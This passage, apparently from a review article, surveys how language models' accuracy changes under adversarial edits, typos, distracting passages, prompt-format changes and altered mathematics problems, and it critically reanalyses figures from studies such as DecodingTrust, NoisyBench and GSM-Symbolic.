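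Even AdvGLUE++ used edits found by attacking much smaller models, and a search that queried GPT-4 directly would probably have found more edits that mislead it. The open models may have inherited some of the GPT models' weaknesses, because Alpaca's training data included answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna's included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. But edits aimed at StableVicuna, a further-trained version of Vicuna, did less damage than edits aimed at Vicuna.

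AdvGLUE++ may also make GPT-4 look worse than it is. *DecodingTrust* describes no human check of the new labels, whereas workers rejected more than half of the edits they were shown for AdvGLUE. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE's altered QQP questions and 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ questions aimed at Alpaca. QQP has two possible answers, so 23.1% is far worse than guessing. The edits had probably changed the right answer to some items. If a synonym slightly changes the meaning of one question, the pair may no longer match, and a model that gives the correct answer is then marked wrong.

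Typos avoid much of this problem because they rarely change what a sentence means. When Wang and colleagues compared methods, the workers agreed most about the typo items, even before the filtering. Typos aimed at BERT and RoBERTa misled GPT-4 9.4% of the time, while those aimed at Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna misled it 28.1%, 34.1% and 35.5% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the looser filtering, but the difference is still the best evidence in *DecodingTrust* that GPT-4 was brittle when the edits were well matched to it.

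### Random misspellings and unusual styles

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ measure something close to the worst case, because a program searched for edits that would cause mistakes. Most users' typos are accidental. *DecodingTrust* also tested errors of this kind, using 872 sentences from SST-2 with common misspellings, extra spaces and similar slips. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%, a difference of five sentences, and GPT-3.5's fell from 88.7% to 87.4%. By contrast, GPT-4 lost 17 points on AdvGLUE's altered review sentences.

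Rarer kinds of language lowered scores more. Replacing words with Shakespearean ones, such as "doth" for "do", lowered GPT-4's score by about 2 points and GPT-3.5's by about 5. When a program rewrote whole sentences in a biblical style, GPT-4 fell to 83.1% and GPT-3.5 to 63.1%. Rewriting them as tweets, a style that both models had probably seen often in training, reduced GPT-4 only to 90.6%. Some of these drops may come from rewriting that lost part of a review's original opinion, but GPT-4 still scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on the same sentences.

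### Successive versions of the same model

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether each release in a model series is more robust than the one before. It covered three versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4 and three of GPT-4o, and later several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The models answered GLUE questions and their AdvGLUE counterparts, with either no solved examples or three. Some runs also altered the instructions or the solved examples.

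Newer versions were not steadily better, and some were clearly worse. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 18.9% on unaltered SST-2 sentences, where random guessing would score 50% and the other two versions scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs often didn't use the required answer format, so its low scores are poor evidence that it misclassified the reviews. The January 2024 version did better than the November one, but not better than the oldest, from June 2023. With three solved examples in the prompt, the June version had the smaller relative drop in 16 of 28 comparisons.

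The GPT-4 results are similar. The newest of the four versions, from April 2024, was the worst on most tasks. With three solved examples, the versions scored 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and 68.5% on unaltered MNLI questions, from oldest to newest. Without solved examples, the newest had the largest relative drop in 10 of 15 comparisons, and the oldest had the smallest in every comparison on MNLI and QQP. GPT-4o's last version, from November 2024, did no better overall than its first. With three solved examples, it had the smallest drops on SST-2 but the largest on MNLI.

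The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights had the smallest drop on QNLI but also the worst accuracy in most settings. Liu and colleagues traced many of the Llama models' errors on this task to the label "not_entailment", which the models process as five pieces. The models often seemed to understand the question but did not write the label exactly.

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. Starting in early 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the general GPT-3.5 service weekly, which ran whichever version OpenAI had chosen. In mid-February, accuracy for both original and altered text fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP. According to its release notes, OpenAI switched the service from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on 16 February. GPT-4's weekly scores hardly changed.

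Liu and colleagues conclude that OpenAI did not consider these adversarial examples when upgrading its models. That is plausible, but their results depend so heavily on answer formats that they show only roughly how easily the text itself misleads each version. The results are better evidence that an update can lower accuracy on simple tasks that the previous version handled well.

### Typos and reasoning models

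The 2026 results do not clearly show that reasoning models handle typos better, although they have more room than GPT-4 had in 2023 to notice a typo and work out what the user meant. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that random keyboard slips and swapped letters both lowered the accuracy of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while filler words had little effect.

Larger models were less affected by typos but still lost accuracy on some tasks. In a model with 70 billion parameters, swapped letters lowered accuracy by 13 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but made no real difference on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Keyboard slips lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points with reasoning on, the largest drop from such slips among the configurations tested. This drop was 1.6 times as large as with reasoning off, although the two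 modes were almost equally accurate on clean text.

These losses are much larger than the half point GPT-4 lost to random misspellings in 2023, but the tasks are different. The tone of a review is usually spread over several words, and a reader can miss one of them without getting the answer wrong. A mathematics problem may depend on a single word, and an early misreading can affect every later step. The density of the typos also matters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with a one-letter slip in every second, third or fourth word, far more than in most people's writing. All three did worse, by different amounts, which suggests typos could change which model scores best.

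### Irrelevant and misleading passages

Developers increasingly connect models to search engines, documents and other tools, and much of the text from these sources is irrelevant to the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such text with NoisyBench, a set of 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. The tests cover questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, social bias and similar concerns, and the use of tools. Lee and colleagues ran each question alone, after unrelated documents, after unrelated chat conversations, and after a passage that resembled the question but didn't help answer it.

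The first two kinds of added text are random noise. The passages that resemble the question are meant to mislead, but no program searched for wording that would make a particular model fail. Those for the document questions came from the original tests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the others. Gemini then checked that the passages neither gave away nor changed the answer, and Lee and colleagues removed 2.7% of the data after this check. Most of the added text was over 12,000 tokens long.

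The table gives each model's average score on the questions alone and its relative drop with each kind of added text. All seven are reasoning models, and most date from 2025.

| Model | Questions alone | Random documents | Random chats | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 9% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 8% | 19% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 72.4 | 25% | 18% | 34% |
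| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 72.0 | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 58.8 | 15% | 16% | 41% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 58.4 | 23% | 20% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion weights | 32.4 | 64% | 29% | 81% |

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The 80% drop is for the smallest DeepSeek model, which was already weak, and it depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model's fall from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use test largely determines the result. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the DeepSeek model's drop is 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with misleading passages is 29% instead of 38%.

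The drops behind those averages also varied widely between tasks. With misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining several documents and from 70.2 to 35.2 on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. It fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA, another document test.

Random text lowered two models' scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, much less than misleading passages did. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents and to 84.0 with random chats. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0 to 87.0 and 85.0 with random text. Lee and colleagues write that random text alone was enough to make models give biased answers, but the scores they cite, 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, are listed in their table under misleading passages. Random text did affect some tasks strongly. Unrelated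 chats cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a simulated shop's customer service tasks from 74.8 to 40.0.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found much smaller effects of irrelevant text than NoisyBench did. It tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and average accuracy moved by less than a point in nearly every setting. The largest loss was 2.1 points, for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. The newer models could explain part of the difference, but both studies tested gpt-oss-120b. Its score fell 15% with random documents in NoisyBench and changed by at most 0.6 points in *The Illusion of Robustness*. The length of the added text and the choice of tasks must therefore matter a great deal.

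A stable average can still conceal changed answers, because gains offset losses, and *The Illusion of Robustness* takes its title from this effect.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Writing out the steps might help a model recognize and ignore an irrelevant passage. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this with 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, some of which included an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

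In NoisyBench, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy for every model and in every test when the questions came with misleading passages. Lee and colleagues found this by having the models answer each question five times and sorting the answers by length. Without the passages, the longer answers were more accurate in some tests and less accurate in others. The models also wrote more when the added text resembled the question more closely, but not when it was simply longer. Lee and colleagues think the models mistook the passages for useful information and kept going back to them.

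Limiting how much a model reasons might not help. A model may write more because it is already confused, and cutting it short would then save time without correcting the answer. Lee and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so NoisyBench cannot show whether training a model to reason makes it more or less easily misled.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the larger ones generally lost less accuracy. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion, and the models with 14 and 32 billion did about equally well.

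Tools made the problem worse. When Lee and colleagues gave the reasoning models a search tool and a calculator, the models scored higher on clean questions but lower than the same models without tools when the questions included distracting text. A model that treats a misleading passage as fact may search for more information that supports it, and each result makes the mistake harder to undo. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) also tested models that use tools, and found that reasoning models were less robust than others in most of its scenarios. In their written reasoning, they often invented an explanation for the noise instead of ignoring it.

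Lee and colleagues found that better prompts rarely helped, and that ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples usually made the models worse. Reinforcement learning worked better, especially with an additional reward for quoting the useful part of the text before answering. With misleading passages, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 24.6 to 33.4, but it raised the score of a version with 30 billion weights only from 41.6 to 44.4.

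## Does the answer still depend on how the prompt is written?

Unlike a fine-tuned BERT, a prompted model depends on how someone writes the request. The writer chooses an instruction, usually some solved examples and the characters that separate them, and, in a multiple-choice test, the order of the options. Each choice can change the result. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers when someone words or formats the request differently without changing its meaning.

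In 2021, reordering four solved examples could move one version of GPT-3 from near guessing to near the best results of the time. Larger models are steadier on tasks that are easy for them. But in a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o's score on a standard set of exam questions ranged from 33% to 79%, depending on a single character in the prompt. In a 2026 test built from law school admission exams, changing the prompt hardly affected the strongest reasoning models. They answered almost every question correctly, so the prompt had little room to make a difference.

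### The order of the solved examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 four solved examples from SST-2, the film review task, and had it label new reviews. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried each set in every possible order. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They also wrote 14 other prompt formats, including question-and-answer layouts and imitation web pages. Some formats did better on average, but accuracy still varied a lot with the examples.

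They traced the instability to three biases:

- Majority label: the model favours the answer that is most common among the examples.
- Recency: it favours answers near the end of the prompt. When three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half of them were positive.
- Common words: it favours answers that are frequent in ordinary text. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

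Together, these biases mostly shift the model's probabilities towards one label, whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues measured the shift by putting "N/A" where the review should go. An unbiased model would rate this 50% positive, but GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If the model rates a review 55% positive and 45% negative, the corrected scores are 0.55 ÷ 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 ÷ 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. This calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and needed no extra labeled data.

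Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, applied calibration to the largest GPT-2 model and found that accuracy rose but still varied widely with the order of the examples. Their main experiment covered eleven tasks and six models, from a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights to the full GPT-3. They tested five sets of examples in 24 orders each, except on the full GPT-3, where cost limited them to two sets and 12 orders.

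The table gives the average accuracy on five of the tasks, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Task | GPT-3, 2.7 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 78.0% (10.7) | 93.9% (0.6) | 50.9% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 76.8% (11.7) | 91.0% (1.0) | 50.0% |
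| Subj (is a sentence subjective or objective?) | 49.1% (2.9) | 71.2% (7.3) | 50.0% |
| CB (inference, three labels) | 50.4% (0.7) | 75.1% (5.1) | 51.8% |
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 48.6% (1.9) | 70.8% (2.8) | 52.7% |

The smaller model varied a lot on reviews and little on the other three tasks, where it was no better than guessing. The full GPT-3 was steady on reviews and varied more on the tasks it could only partly do. Its standard deviation was at most 1.0 on the four of eleven tasks where it scored above 90%, and between 2.7 and 7.3 on the four where it scored between 70% and 76%. A prompt has little effect on a model that is guessing or nearly always right. Scale therefore seems to have moved the sensitivity to harder tasks without removing it, although the figures for the full GPT-3 are less certain because they come from few runs. For comparison, Lu and colleagues cite earlier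 work in which repeated fine-tuning runs from different starting points usually had a standard deviation below 1%.

Knowing which order of examples worked well for one model did not help find a good order for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. Across all 24 orders, the rank correlation between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05, so a developer could not use the cheaper model to find a prompt for the more expensive one. *Order Matters* (2025), which separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of ordering them, also reports that universally good orders are hard to find.

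Most of the bad orders made a model give nearly every question the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to choose better orders without labeled data. They had the model write new test inputs, ran every order on them, and picked the orders whose labels had the most even mix. With a related measure based on the model's confidence, the method improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the original score. For the smaller GPT-3 on SST-2, it cut the standard deviation from 10.7 to 4.2 but raised average accuracy only from 78.0% to 80.2%.

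Adding more examples did not reliably help. In the GPT-2 models, the variation between orders remained high and sometimes grew. However, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) later found that models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order.

### Does the instruction's meaning matter?

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick studied whether models use the content of an instruction at all. They trained several models on NLI with more than 30 templates, some that described the task and others that were misleading or irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), for example, an instructive template asks, after the premise, whether the hypothesis is true, a misleading one asks whether the paragraph starts with "the", and an irrelevant one inserts the remark "Single-family zoning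 is bad for American cities."

With only a few training examples, the models often learned as fast from misleading and irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. The choice of words the model had to produce as labels mattered more than the meaning of the instruction. Results were mixed for instruction-tuned models given no examples. Labeled examples can define a task on their own, so a model trained on them may barely need the instruction. Still, the result with few training examples shows that high accuracy with a sensible prompt is not evidence that the model followed it.

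A paraphrase test checks whether answers change when a prompt is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues ran one of the largest in *State of What Art?* (2024). Ten of their 39 tasks were simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and the other 29 came from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. According to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the study covered over 6.5 million instances on 20 models, and different paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

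Two features of the design probably enlarged the effect. For the simple language tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues chose the ten with the lowest scores in earlier work. For the BIG-bench tasks, they counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model's score would fall if a paraphrased prompt led it to word a correct answer differently.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao and colleagues measured how wording affects answers to open-ended requests. They created ten paraphrases of every request in a small chat test and ran ChatGPT and six open models on the originals and the paraphrases. An evaluator estimated the chance that each answer was better than a reference model's answer. For each request, they recorded each model's best and worst results across the eleven wordings, then averaged the best results and the worst results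 separately over all requests.

According to figures Sadrieh cites, the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights scored 9.38% with the worst wordings, 45.48 points below its score of about 55% with the best ones. It did better on average than the version with 7 billion weights, but its scores varied more across wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

No single prompt would have produced the 9.38%, because the worst wording could be different for every request. The 45-point gap also depends on how many wordings Cao and colleagues tried. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 16 points, the best and worst of eleven tries will typically be about 50 points apart. The gap therefore describes how bad an unlucky wording can be for one request. A user who picks one wording for everything would see much less variation in the average score.

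### One character and a reversed ranking

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found gaps in accuracy of up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, which differed in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. It measured these gaps with FormatSpread, a program that samples plausible formats for a task, tests a model with each one and reports the range of accuracy. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so a comparison that uses one fixed format can favour a model by accident.

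In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between one solved example and the next, keeping the questions, examples and instruction the same. They tried 30 characters, including punctuation marks, symbols and the line break. They put the examples and the question into a single user message, as an ordinary user might, and did not tune the setup for high scores.

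The table shows their results on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on many subjects.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of 30 | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 18.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 23.5 |
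| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 45.6 |

The separator between the examples can reverse the ranking of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen model. With "@", GPT-4o scores 78.6% and wins by more than 13 points, since Qwen scores at most 65.0% with any separator. With "?", GPT-4o scores 33.0% and loses by more than 8 points, since Qwen never scores below 41.5%. Each comparison uses the same separator for both models, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models in first place by choosing the right character.

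The spread is a harsh measure because it depends only on the two most extreme results. GPT-4o's 33.0% is about four standard deviations below its average. Without that result, its standard deviation would fall from 8.8 points to between 5 and 6, about the same as Gemma's. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had one exceptional failure and otherwise more ordinary variation, though that variation is still enough to reorder models with similar scores.

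Su and colleagues concluded that larger models are just as brittle, but their figures are mixed. The Llama model with 70 billion weights had a smaller spread than the one with 8 billion on MMLU (16.1 points versus 18.3) and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (2.6 versus 5.8). On CommonsenseQA, the larger model had the larger spread (40 versus 29.1).

They also studied why the separator matters, using a task in which the model looks up an entry in a list. The small Llama's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. Compared with a space, a line break raised the model's attention to the entry it needed by 25%. A poor separator may therefore make it harder for the model to tell where one example ends and the next begins.

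### Why a harmless rewording changes the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a more general cause inside the network. As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Two prompts with the same meaning should ideally end up with similar states. Liu and Chu relate the distance between the states to the change in the output with an approximate limit:

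change in log-probability of the right answer ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the two states

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the state changes. If the distance between the two prompts' states shrank towards zero from layer to layer, the prompts would have to give almost the same answer. But in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, the distance grew from nearly 0 to about 70. By contrast, most layers of an image classifier tend to bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the language models became less sensitive to the prompt.

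The limit is weaker evidence than the intervention, because a high limit allows a large change in the answer but does not cause one, and the approximation is accurate only when the two states are close. Liu and Chu also tested only models with up to 4 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to the strongest systems. In the models they tested, the prompt template usually influenced the output scores more than the question did.

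Sadrieh's results help explain why nobody can find one best template and use it for every question. He tested four models from two families and divided the variation in their answers to individual questions into its sources. On average, 54% came from the interaction between template and question. A wording that helped with one question hurt with another, and few templates were best or worst across all questions. The share exceeded 70% on ANLI and on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. These changes partly cancel in an average, so a model's overall accuracy can vary much less between templates than its individual answers do.

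### Reducing the effect

The simplest remedy that Su and colleagues tried was adding a line to the prompt saying that the questions were "separated by X", with the actual character in place of X. Averaged over all the separators, this raised Qwen's accuracy on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9% and the larger Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%. On ARC-Challenge, the gains were only 1.5 to 5 points. Fine-tuning a small Llama on data with varied separators did not help, possibly because the data contained no solved examples for them to separate.

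A model can try to repair a damaged instruction before following it. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) altered six instructions for each of three GLUE tasks, searching for the edits that reduced accuracy most. They tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and Flan-T5, a smaller instruction-tuned model from Google. On average, misspelling words reduced accuracy by 7.7% of its original value, and replacing words reduced it by 17.4%.

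When the model rewrote the instruction before using it, the average loss shrank by 41.7%. A version fine-tuned to repair instructions this way, and allowed to do so repeatedly, cut the loss by 59.2%. Its training data came partly from PromptBench, the library that also supplied the six instructions, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with that material. Taking a majority vote over several rewritten instructions cut the loss by 33.3%. Replacing words to make the instruction more predictable as text increased the loss.

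Simple repair worked much better on misspellings, where the loss fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, than on replaced words, where it fell only from 17.4% to 13.0%. A misspelling usually shows what the original word was. A replacement such as "emotion" for "sentiment" leaves a readable sentence with a slightly different meaning, so the model may not detect anything to repair.

These methods leave the model's weights alone or add a separate repair step, so a developer has to apply them every time. A developer can instead train the model on several wordings of each request. Sadrieh found that this raised average accuracy the most but did not reliably make answers to the same question more stable. He traced the problem to conflicts between the wordings during training. Each wording produces its own small correction to every weight, and for 57% of the weights, at least two of these corrections went in opposite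 directions. Averaging the corrections discarded about a fifth of the total correction.

Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest corrections, finds the direction most of the remaining corrections share for each weight, and averages only the corrections in that direction. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops corrections at random and scales up the rest, then combines them in the same way. When he used these methods to train all of a model's weights, they nearly halved the variation in answers to individual questions with little loss of accuracy.

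### Do reasoning models vary less?

Some of the 2026 evidence concerns older models. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded medical exam questions for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several models trained on medical text. The models mostly tolerated simple synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original wording and when the vocabulary changed, though in the second case it ignored the required answer format. When the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary edema.

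One of the replacements listed in Alkaeed's study changes the meaning, turning "auscultation" (listening to the body) into "stethoscope". Some answers may therefore have changed because the questions did. The study is better evidence that medical training does not make a model immune to rewording than it is of how current systems behave.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven newer models with up to about 30 billion weights, from Google's Gemma 4, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They asked each model science, mathematics and truthfulness questions in three ways: directly, with a request to reason step by step, and with solved examples that showed the reasoning. Changing the prompt altered the ranking of the models. But some apparent failures, especially by Phi-4-Reasoning on mathematics, occurred because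 the scoring program could not extract the answers.

The order of the answer options can also distort a test. Manik and Wang first prepared a version of the truthfulness test in which the right answer was option A in all 500 questions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100% on that version, compared with 23.8% after they shuffled the options. In a study by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4, an older model, lost about 2.8% of its accuracy when they changed the order of the choices.

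The strongest models in these studies varied much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It used a minimal prompt that just asked for the answer, a structured prompt that told the model to act as an expert instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating options, and a constrained prompt that allowed only a letter as the reply. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on 1,037 questions from ten earlier tests.

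| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| QwQ, 32 billion weights | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion weights | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion weights | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

None of the eight models showed a statistically significant difference between prompts on these questions. Ku also showed that any differences for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were smaller than two points. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect either. But the claim in the title depends on the prompt. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 100% with the minimal prompt but missed one question with the structured prompt and three with the letter-only one. DeepSeek-R1 missed one with the minimal prompt and none with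 the others. Differences this small may be due to chance.

GPT-5 missed only about one question in eighty, so its accuracy had little room to vary. The two small models had plenty of room and still moved by no more than 1.5 points, which makes their results more informative. On the 77-question test, the small Llama ranged from 53.2% to 70.1%, but that pattern did not reappear on the larger set. Its accuracy was too uneven for Ku to rule out a two-point difference. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, as Sadrieh's results show.

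Ku's experiment also used three prompts without solved examples, whereas Su and colleagues tried 30 ways of separating such examples, so both results may hold. The instruction may have little effect on a reasoning model that receives a clear question and can choose how to work through it, but an unusual layout could still cause the same model to make mistakes. Ku did not compare the prompts with reasoning turned off, so it is unclear whether reasoning produced the stability. A fairer test of the strongest models would use questions that they get right only 60 or 70% of the time, since the full GPT-3 varied most in that range in 2021.

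## Do they still solve a familiar problem once its details are changed?

A model that answers a well-known exam question may have worked it out or be repeating a solution from its training text. To tell the two apart, researchers keep the structure of a known problem, change its details and compare the scores. In 2024, many small open models lost accuracy on school mathematics when the names and numbers changed, though part of that loss came from sampling error and larger numbers, and GPT-4o lost almost none. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and that of OpenAI's first reasoning model by about 15, but a 2026 replication found almost no loss after removing clauses that could reasonably affect the answer. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini still lost 24 points on exam questions when "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option.

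### What a drop can mean

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, raises the score on the original questions but not on altered versions the model has never seen. Accuracy should therefore fall on the new versions if the model recalls solutions, but not if it works them out.

A drop in score can have other causes. Larger numbers make arithmetic mistakes more likely, an added clause may make a question ambiguous, and a changed set of options may make it harder. With only 100 questions, the score can also move by several points through chance. Removing one of these causes can weaken the test in another way. *GSM-SEM*, a 2026 method, changes the people, objects and relationships in a problem but keeps the original calculation and answer. This makes the arithmetic no harder, but a model that had memorised the original answer would still answer correctly.

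### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from Apple. They took 100 questions from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template. One question describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings, and asks how many are bouncy balls. Its template replaces the names and numbers with variables, sets the values each variable can take, and adds conditions that keep the answer a whole number. The team generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 in all, and checked ten per template by hand.

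They tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples in the prompt and having it write a chain of thought before each answer. They also made harder versions of the problems by adding one or two clauses. For example, a question about the price of a phone call gained a second price cut after 25 minutes and then a 25% discount on bills over $10. The table gives the accuracy of seven models, and its last column is for variants with an added clause that should not affect the answer.

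| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause harder | Two clauses harder | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
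| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. Among the smaller models, Gemma and Phi lost about 4 to 8 points, while Llama 3 lost none. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more.

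The extra clauses lowered the smaller models' scores far more, but the clauses also make the problems harder, so the drop alone is not evidence of recall. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 86% of three-step problems and 74% of six-step problems without any change in how it reasons. The reasoning model o1-preview, however, stayed between 92.7% and 95.4% on all three levels of difficulty.

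Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain why most models did better on the original questions. They went further in their conclusion, proposing that current language models cannot genuinely reason and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published scores and found much weaker evidence for that conclusion. They treated each answer as a trial with a fixed chance of success. Under this assumption, a model that is right 87% of the time will typically score within about 3.4 points of 87 on 100 questions (the square root of 100 × 0.87 × 0.13). The variation between sets of variants that had struck Mirzadeh and colleagues is roughly what chance alone would produce.

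When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no statistically significant difference between the original questions and the variants. Phi-2, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better.

Two of those four results are doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same variant score, 25.6%, for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, which scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. They also list the same variant score, 74.6%, for the two versions of Llama 3 8B, which scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Different models seldom match to a tenth of a point, so one row of each pair is probably a copying error.

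The test by Ivanova and colleagues can also miss real drops, because it has only 100 original questions. Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights lost almost 8 points, which was not statistically significant. To look for a general trend, they compared groups of seven models, one from each family. The largest models in each family did significantly worse on the variants (p = 0.047), while the drop for the smallest just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence that models in general lose some accuracy.

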